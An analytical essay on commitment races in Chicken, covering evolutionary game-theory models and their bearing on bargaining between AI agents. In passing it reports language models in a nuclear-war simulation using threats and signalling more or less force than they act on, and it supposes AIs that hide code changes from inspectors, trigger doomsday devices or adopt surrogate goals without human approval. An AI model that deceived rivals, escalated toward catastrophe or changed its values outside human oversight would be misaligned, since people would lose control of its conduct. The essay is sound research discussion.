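But Alice doesn't have to identify each unresponsive driver. If she knows that such drivers are common enough, she won't lock in against anyone she can't identify. Responsive drivers then benefit too, although they would have given way if she had locked in.

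### Stubborn drivers in a population

Suppose a share *x* of drivers always go straight. The rest are responsive, meaning they recognise these stubborn drivers and swerve for them. When two responsive drivers meet, both swerve. This assumes they can trust each other, because either could gain 1 by going straight if the other was sure to swerve.

Suppose a share *x* of drivers are stubborn and the rest are responsive. A stubborn driver gets −10 against a stubborn driver and +1 against a responsive one, for an average of −10*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 − 11*x*. A responsive driver gets −1 against a stubborn driver and 0 against a responsive one, for an average of −*x*. The two types earn the same when 1 − 11*x* = −*x*, which means 10% of drivers are stubborn.

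| Share of stubborn drivers | Stubborn driver's average payoff | Responsive driver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| 10% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 20% | −1.20 | −0.20 |

If the more successful type becomes more common, the share of stubborn drivers will settle at 10%. At that point everyone gets −0.1 on average, and one meeting in a hundred ends in a crash. Without any stubborn drivers, everyone would get 0. Being stubborn can therefore benefit an individual when few others are stubborn, but it makes the population worse off.

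Stubborn drivers gain because they go straight while others swerve. Failing to notice a commitment is not an advantage in itself, since a driver who noticed nothing and always swerved would earn exactly as much as a responsive driver.

If the responsive drivers can't tell who is stubborn, the result depends on what they do instead. If they are cautious and swerve for everyone, nothing changes, because they were already swerving in every meeting. So stubborn drivers can profit from other people's caution without anyone recognising them.

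But always swerving isn't the best choice if fewer than 10% of other drivers go straight. Suppose that 5% are stubborn and that each responsive driver chooses the best reply to the population as a whole. In equilibrium, responsive drivers go straight about 5.3% of the time, which brings the overall share going straight to 10%. Everyone then gets −0.1 on average, so stubborn drivers have no advantage. The same is true for any share of stubborn drivers up to 10%. Above that, responsive drivers always swerve and do better than stubborn drivers.

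### Does deeper reasoning pay?

The stubborn drivers do well without reasoning, as long as there are few of them. Economists have asked more generally whether evolution favours players who reason further ahead. In their models, types that earn more than average become more common.

In *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, a working paper later published in a journal in 1993, Stahl (1991) looked for an evolutionary reason for game theorists' usual assumption that players are highly intelligent. Some players in the model are "dumb" and always make the same move. A smart-1 player knows how common each kind of dumb player is and chooses a best reply to some way the others might play. A smart-2 player also predicts what smart-1 players will do, and so on.

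Stahl found that moves which can't survive repeated reasoning of this kind die out, along with the dumb players who make them. But a dumb player who happens to make a good move does as well as a smart player who worked it out. If the population's overall behaviour settles down, no level of smartness dies out or takes over. If there is a limit to how smart players can be, dumb players never die out, even when behaviour doesn't settle.

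These results assume that the population plays a single game over and over. Stahl thought smart players would probably do better if the game varied, but only because a dumb player makes the same move in every game. If dumb players could inherit a separate move for each game, he expected the smart players' advantage to disappear.

Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, studied players who inherit a level in the cognitive hierarchy, rather than a move for a particular game, and apply it to any game they meet. When players can't observe each other's level, evolution in games like Chicken leads the population to make each choice in its equilibrium proportion. With the payoffs used here, drivers would go straight 10% of the time overall.

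For example, one-fifth of drivers could be at level 0 and go straight half the time, while the other four-fifths are at level 1 and always swerve. Both choices then have an average payoff of −0.1, so drivers who reason more deeply do no better than the others. A population with only one level is unstable. In *Evolution of theories of mind*, Mohlin (2012) uses level-k theory and also finds that lower levels can survive alongside higher ones.

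Mohlin also considers players who recognise opponents at lower levels than their own, but not at higher ones. Two players at the same level recognise each other and play the equilibrium. If there are at least two levels above level 0, he finds that level-0 players die out in games like Chicken and that all the other levels become equally common.

This result relies on both players doing equally well whenever one goes straight and the other swerves. In Chicken, the driver who goes straight does better, and Mohlin's rules lead to a different outcome. Suppose that drivers are at levels 0 to 2. A level-2 driver recognises that a level-1 driver will swerve and goes straight, so level 1 does badly and dies out. But a level-2 driver swerves for a level-0 driver, who goes straight half the time. The level-0 driver therefore gets +0.5 on average against level 2, while two level-2 drivers get only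 −0.1 each when they meet. Levels 0 and 2 do equally well when about 23% of drivers are at level 0. Level-0 drivers, who choose at random, therefore survive because level-2 drivers recognise them and swerve.

Shallow reasoners can have a similar advantage in the Traveler's Dilemma. Two players each claim an amount up to 200. If the claims match, both get that amount. If they differ, both get the lower claim, but the player who made it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Each player wants to claim slightly less than the other, so players who reason this through make the lowest possible claim.

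In the Traveler's Dilemma, a level-1 player claims 196. A level-2 player who recognises this claims 195, so level 2 gets 197 and level 1 gets 193. But when two level-2 players recognise each other, they play the equilibrium and get almost nothing. Mohlin says the lower types have a commitment advantage, because their limited reasoning commits them to a less destructive choice. This advantage depends on others recognising their level. When levels are hidden, evolution in this game favours the deepest reasoners.

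Depth of reasoning also matters when players learn about each other over many rounds. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated players at levels 0 to 4 that were much like the belief-forming programs in Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek tests.

The simulated agents played hide-and-seek and battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. Battle of the sexes resembles Chicken if we think of insisting on one's own preference as going straight and giving in as swerving, though failing to agree is much less harmful than a crash.

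In hide-and-seek, deeper reasoners beat shallower ones, and evolution left only the deepest. In battle of the sexes, level-1 players did best of all when their partner reasoned more deeply than they did, but two level-1 players failed to coordinate. The population became a mixture of levels 1 and 2. When the simulation included both games, levels 1 and 2 still dominated once battle of the sexes was common enough. Level-0 players died out except when each game lasted only one round, which left no time to learn about an opponent.

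Shallow reasoners can have an advantage in these models even if deeper reasoning doesn't require a bigger brain or more time. Adding those requirements would help them further. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, found that limited reasoning can also evolve in the centipede game, where players decide whether to take a growing pot or pass it on. It did so if players sometimes made reasoning mistakes and the prospect of higher future gains tempted them to continue.

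### Where deeper reasoning wins

Deeper reasoning is most valuable in games like hide-and-seek, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither has any reason to accommodate a predictable opponent. But in Chicken, even a much smarter driver does better by swerving for a stubborn opponent than by crashing.

It can also help players cooperate. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that infers what others want and believe, and cooperates with those it judges to be like itself. Cooperation emerged in an evolving population that included this agent. The responsive drivers in the population example need a similar ability, because they swerve for each other only if each trusts the other not to take advantage.

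Understanding other minds is especially useful when games keep changing. In the simulated tournaments of *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, agents with theory of mind had a clear advantage once the games varied, while fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat did very badly. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014) found that when new games appeared at a moderate rate, players who can attribute preferences to their opponents did better than players who learn each game by repeating it. For example, if Bob has learned from other games how much Alice fears injury, he can use this the first time they play Chicken, whereas a player who learns only by repetition may have to crash before he learns how to play against her.

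## Does shallow reasoning weaken the case for commitment races?

When Alice thinks about throwing out her steering wheel, she usually can't tell what kind of driver Bob is. She has to estimate how likely he is to swerve if she commits, then compare her expected payoff with what she would get by keeping the wheel. If Bob is bad at recognising commitments, she has less incentive to race to make one, but he is more likely to crash into her if she commits anyway.

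### When is committing worth the risk?

Suppose Bob notices a commitment with probability *n*, believes one he has noticed with probability *b*, and yields to one he believes with probability *r*. If he doesn't notice or doesn't believe it, he does what he would have done anyway, which is to swerve with probability *w*. If he recognises it but refuses to yield, he goes straight. The probability that he swerves is then

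*s* = *nbr* + (1 − *nb*)*w*.

Committing gives Alice +1 if he swerves and −10 if he doesn't, an average of 11*s* − 10. Swerving gives her *w* − 1 on average, so committing is better when *s* is above (9 + *w*)/11. These numbers are only illustrative.

If Bob swerves half the time by default, he must swerve at least 86.4% of the time after Alice commits for committing to be as good for her as swerving. If he completes each step of reasoning 90% of the time, he swerves 82.4% of the time, and she gets −0.94 by committing and −0.5 by swerving. If he completes each step 95% of the time, he swerves 90.6% of the time, and committing gives her −0.03. Committing and swerving are equally good for her when he completes each step about 92.5% of the time.

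This assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If the same tenth of drivers miss every commitment, and everyone else always notices, believes and yields, 95% of drivers swerve and Alice should commit. She needs to know how common failures are at each step and whether they are spread across all her rivals or concentrated in a few.

She does worse if Bob refuses to yield than if he fails to notice her commitment, because a Bob who hasn't noticed may still swerve by luck. The table shows how much this depends on what Bob does by default.

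| How often Bob swerves by default | Recognition needed if he always yields to what he recognises | Yielding needed if he always recognises |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 82% |
| 50% | 73% | 86% |
| 80% | 45% | 89% |
| 90% | any above 0% | 90% |

Poor recognition therefore removes the incentive to commit only if rivals are fairly bold. If Bob is cautious, Alice risks little if he misses her commitment, so even a small chance that he will recognise it can make committing worthwhile. If he swerves by default more than 90% of the time, she does better by going straight than by swerving even without a commitment. She then gains from committing only if Bob yields to commitments he recognises more often than he swerves by default.

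Many language models may be this cautious. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including an ordinary and a high-stakes version of Chicken. Twenty of the models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking. The index combines Chicken with games about signalling and cheap talk, so it doesn't show exactly how often the models swerved. But if they swerved more than nine times in ten, a bolder rival could have taken advantage of them without making any commitment.

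The cost of a crash matters too. If Bob swerves half the time by default, Alice needs the following to break even:

| What each driver loses in a crash | How often Bob must swerve once she commits | Reliability needed at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 85% |
| 10 | 86% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 98.5% | 99.3% |

Occasional failures to recognise commitments should therefore discourage commitment most when a crash would be catastrophic, as in a war between powerful AI systems. But Bob should also be more careful when a crash would be worse. If a crash means a loss of 100 and Bob already swerves 99% of the time, Alice can gain from committing even if he rarely recognises her commitment, provided that he swerves more than 99% of the time when he does.

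### The harm from commitments nobody sees

All of this concerns whether Alice *should* commit. How much harm results depends on what she and Bob actually do.

If neither driver can see the other's commitments and both know this, neither has a reason to race to commit first. They play ordinary Chicken, and if both randomise, they crash in one meeting in a hundred.

If both lock in anyway, they always crash. If only Alice locks in, they crash whenever Bob would have gone straight by default.

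If the drivers recognise commitments well, the outcome depends on timing. Suppose each plans to lock in at a random moment during the hour before they meet, but will swerve instead if it learns that the other already has. A driver needs six minutes to see and verify what the other has done. They crash if they lock in within six minutes of each other, which happens 19% of the time.

| | Chance of a crash | Average payoff per driver |
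|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see commitments, and nobody makes one | 1% | −0.1 |
| Nobody can see commitments, and both make one | 100% | −10 |
| Commitments become visible after six minutes, and each driver picks a random moment | 19% | −1.9 |
| Commitments become visible after six minutes, and both drivers rush | 100% | −10 |

Alice has a reason to rush. If she locks in at the start of the hour and Bob still picks a random moment, she gets −0.1 on average, whereas she would get −1 by waiting for him to lock in and then swerving. If both rush, they do as badly as two drivers who can't see each other's commitments. But if Alice expects Bob to rush, she would rather wait and take −1 than crash, so good recognition gives each of them some reason to hold back. Unseen commitments can be worse than a race because a driver that locks in by habit never gets a warning that would make it stop.

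An agent might make such commitments because it overestimates its rivals, because its owner has told it to, or because it trained against rivals who did notice. A language model's training data also includes many accounts of how throwing out the steering wheel wins at Chicken. In Payne's nuclear simulation, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Yet their rivals de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. The few threats that worked came from sides that had already shown they would follow through. The simulation had no binding commitments, but it suggests that models can learn the idea of commitment well before they can rely on rivals to give way.

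### Can capable agents avoid the race?

Kokotajlo's argument in *The Commitment Races problem* assumes that agents will be good at recognising each other's commitments, since AIs may find it easier than people to prove that they are bound. He also expects some AIs to be harder to retaliate against than people, and they may worry less about their reputation if they don't expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit any weakness.

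Kokotajlo considers the objection that a capable AI wouldn't be stupid enough to make a disastrous commitment. He replies that the pressure to commit early may make it act before it is wise enough to see the problem. Another objection is that an AI which falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments for acting in haste, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but doesn't think we should count on it. For both replies, the committing AI only has to think that its rivals will recognise the commitment, whether or not they do.

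*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, disputes the time pressure to commit. It assumes that artificial superintelligences (ASIs), AIs far more capable than any human, learn about each other's commitments by running detailed simulations of each other. An agent then only has to commit before it simulates its rival and before its own thinking becomes too long for the rival to simulate. It can therefore put off simulating its rival until it has thought for as long as it needs and committed to a moderate demand.

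The post also proposes a way to make incompatible demands less destructive. Two agents dividing a pie each commit to a share and to a graduated punishment. If both demand 49%, nothing is lost. If both demand 51%, each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%, and both end up with 47%. Under the same rule, if both demanded 60%, each would end up with only 20%. The damage grows with the size of the disagreement, so the agents can tolerate only small mistakes.

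This solution requires the agents to learn nothing about each other's commitments until they have made their own, and then verify those commitments almost perfectly. They must also understand each other's biases well enough to choose demands that nearly match. An agent that reasons only a few steps ahead may be unable to do any of this.

The post's author at first gave the solution a 75% chance of working, worrying that an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it, but three days later described a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could decide to give way to any rival that had bound itself without knowing about this decision. This seems to have no downside, because it can't encourage a rival that doesn't know about it, and it avoids some crashes. But agents that bind themselves thoughtlessly would then win, and the race could start again. The author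 still thought that graduated punishments might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

DiGiovanni had already argued in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that capable agents may end up in conflict without making any mistake. Both sides regret a war afterwards, but each may have had good reason to risk it if it thought the other would probably back down. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more rivals will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, but disagrees with people who are sure they will avoid it.

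DiGiovanni distinguishes two kinds of problem that people often treat as one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, conditional commitments like FairBot's can secure cooperation that benefits both players, and better verification makes this easier. In Chicken, each driver wants a different outcome, so verifying commitments doesn't settle who should swerve.

A common proposal is for agents to commit to a fair demand and to reject unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni replies that this solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents independently adopt the same policy, or if rivals choose their best response to it. But an agent that waits to learn its rival's demand before choosing its own gives up the chance to influence the rival. Each agent therefore has a reason to ignore what the other demands. Both may be able to recognise commitments and still make sure that what they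 learn doesn't change their own demands.

DiGiovanni and the 2025 post agree that capable agents have reason to commit before they look at their rivals, but disagree about whether the resulting demands will be compatible. The post argues that superintelligent agents will predict each other well enough to meet near the middle. DiGiovanni points out that even agents who share a decision theory may model the problem differently, or expect to meet different kinds of rivals. Agents may also have to bargain before they are anywhere near that capable.

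Even promising ways to avoid conflict can require agents to verify something much harder to check than whether a driver in a game of Chicken has thrown away the steering wheel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, suggested that two agents who disagree about what is fair could make a series of counteroffers. Each offer would be worse for the agent making it and slightly worse for the other, until they reached a deal that was imperfect but better than fighting.

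DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI called Clippy that expects an aligned AI called Friendly to back down if the two don't use this procedure. Clippy refuses to take part because it worries that Friendly will demand more once it knows that they will avoid the worst conflict. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly *would have* demanded if Clippy had refused, and inspecting a lock on Friendly's present behaviour wouldn't be enough for that.

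### Commitments that people make for early systems

People could also lock in bad commitments before AI systems are capable enough to choose their own. DiGiovanni's example is training a system to make fair demands without any other protection against conflict. Like Kokotajlo's two AIs with different definitions of bullying, such a system could end up in conflict whether or not its rivals recognised its commitment.

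The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda describes a less obvious mistake. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the rule would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal. This is something the AI deliberately comes to care about so that its rivals will threaten that instead of what it originally valued, which could reduce the harm from threats. The agenda suggests an exception that permits surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

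Another safeguard would let AIs keep their original demands but fight less destructively if those demands conflict. In one example, an AI demands a 50% say in designing a successor and its rival demands 80%, and the rival would normally respond to the conflict by triggering a doomsday device. If both had adopted what the agenda calls a renegotiation program, each would still try to take over, but the rival wouldn't trigger the device. The program limits the fight only when the other side is using one too, so the AIs have to recognise each other's safeguards, which a shallow reasoner might miss as easily as it might miss a threat.

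According to the agenda, AIs will probably use such methods by default, but this is not overwhelmingly likely, since progress in other abilities may not carry over to reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. The agenda also warns that teaching models to avoid premature commitments could make them delay useful ones.

### Do all three steps improve together?

More capable agents should be better at noticing commitments, at least where there is something to inspect. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that agents that act through readable programs are easier for security teams and automated theorem provers to check. But agents will often have only partial information about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* models this by giving each program a belief about its opponent's program instead of the code itself. For example, one agent might be able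 to question another without seeing its parameters, or might know only that the same company made both.

In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation. We shouldn't expect the same in Chicken, where transparency also increases the benefit of committing to go straight. Suppose Bob swerves half the time by default and always yields to commitments he recognises. If he recognises half of them, he swerves 75% of the time after Alice commits, which isn't often enough to make committing worthwhile. If he recognises all of them, she gains 1.5 by committing instead of swerving.

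It is less clear that greater capability will help agents judge which commitments to believe. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that agents may be unable to inspect all of a rival's code, and that the rival may modify it after inspection. A more capable rival may also be better at hiding such changes. If agents improve at deceiving and at detecting deception at the same rate, their beliefs about each other's commitments may not become more reliable.

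Yielding depends on what an agent values as well as how well it reasons, and Affonso's results suggest that the two can come apart. The 25 models had fairly similar scores for strategic depth, from 0.54 to 0.90, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. They also responded very differently to what an opponent had just done:

| | Cooperated after the opponent cooperated | Cooperated after the opponent defected |
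|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Cooperating in these games differs from yielding in Chicken, and GPT-5 Nano may have ignored its opponents because defecting always had a higher payoff in a single round. The comparison is also uneven because Affonso tested Claude Opus 4.6 and most of the other strongest models only against fixed programs, while the cheaper models also played one another. Still, a rival could not have predicted how a model would respond from how deeply it reasons.

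Experience with an earlier version wouldn't have helped much either. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8% of the time. Affonso reports that the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Part of this fall may be due to model size rather than generation, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. In either case, an agent that had learned how often one model cooperated could be badly wrong about the next.

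Even a narrow ability, such as reasoning backwards from the end of a game, can develop unevenly across models. None of Teo's small Qwen models started defecting in the last round of the public goods game, though they contributed more when the game had no fixed end. In Affonso's tests, the much newer Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, which may reflect a commitment to fairness or a failure to reason backwards.

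Better recognition can make committing worthwhile without making it safe. Suppose Bob notices a commitment 90% of the time, believes 90% of those he notices, and yields to 90% of those he believes. If he also swerves half the time by default, Alice shouldn't commit. If his chances of noticing and believing both rise to 99%, he swerves 89% of the time when she commits. Committing is then worthwhile for Alice, but still leads to a crash 11% of the time. If Bob yielded to only 85% of the commitments he recognised, she shouldn't commit however good his recognition became.

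### When one rival reasons more deeply

A difference in reasoning depth need not cause a crash if the deeper reasoner understands it. Suppose Bob recognises only half of all commitments but always yields to those he recognises. If Alice knows this, she swerves and gets −0.5. If she wrongly assumes that he recognises 95%, as she would in his place, she commits expecting about +0.7 but averages −1.75.

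The models in Payne's simulation sometimes made a similar mistake. When Claude took stronger action than it had signalled, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks Claude did this deliberately and that GPT-5.2 projected its own preference for consistency onto a rival that reasoned differently. We can't be sure Claude planned this, but GPT-5.2's explanation gave it little reason to prepare for it to happen again.

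If the shallower agent is the one that commits, a rival that reasons further ahead will usually see the commitment and swerve. This gives a sophisticated agent a reason to send a very simple one in its place. For example, a sophisticated Alice could build a car that can only go straight and send it to face Bob. If Bob considers only the car, he should swerve, because nothing he does can change its course. But a commenter on the 2025 post argued that refusing to give way to such an agent can still punish the earlier decision to build it. If Alice predicts that Bob will reason this way, she has no reason to build the car. If she builds it because she failed to predict this, Bob's extra step of reasoning leads him to crash into it.
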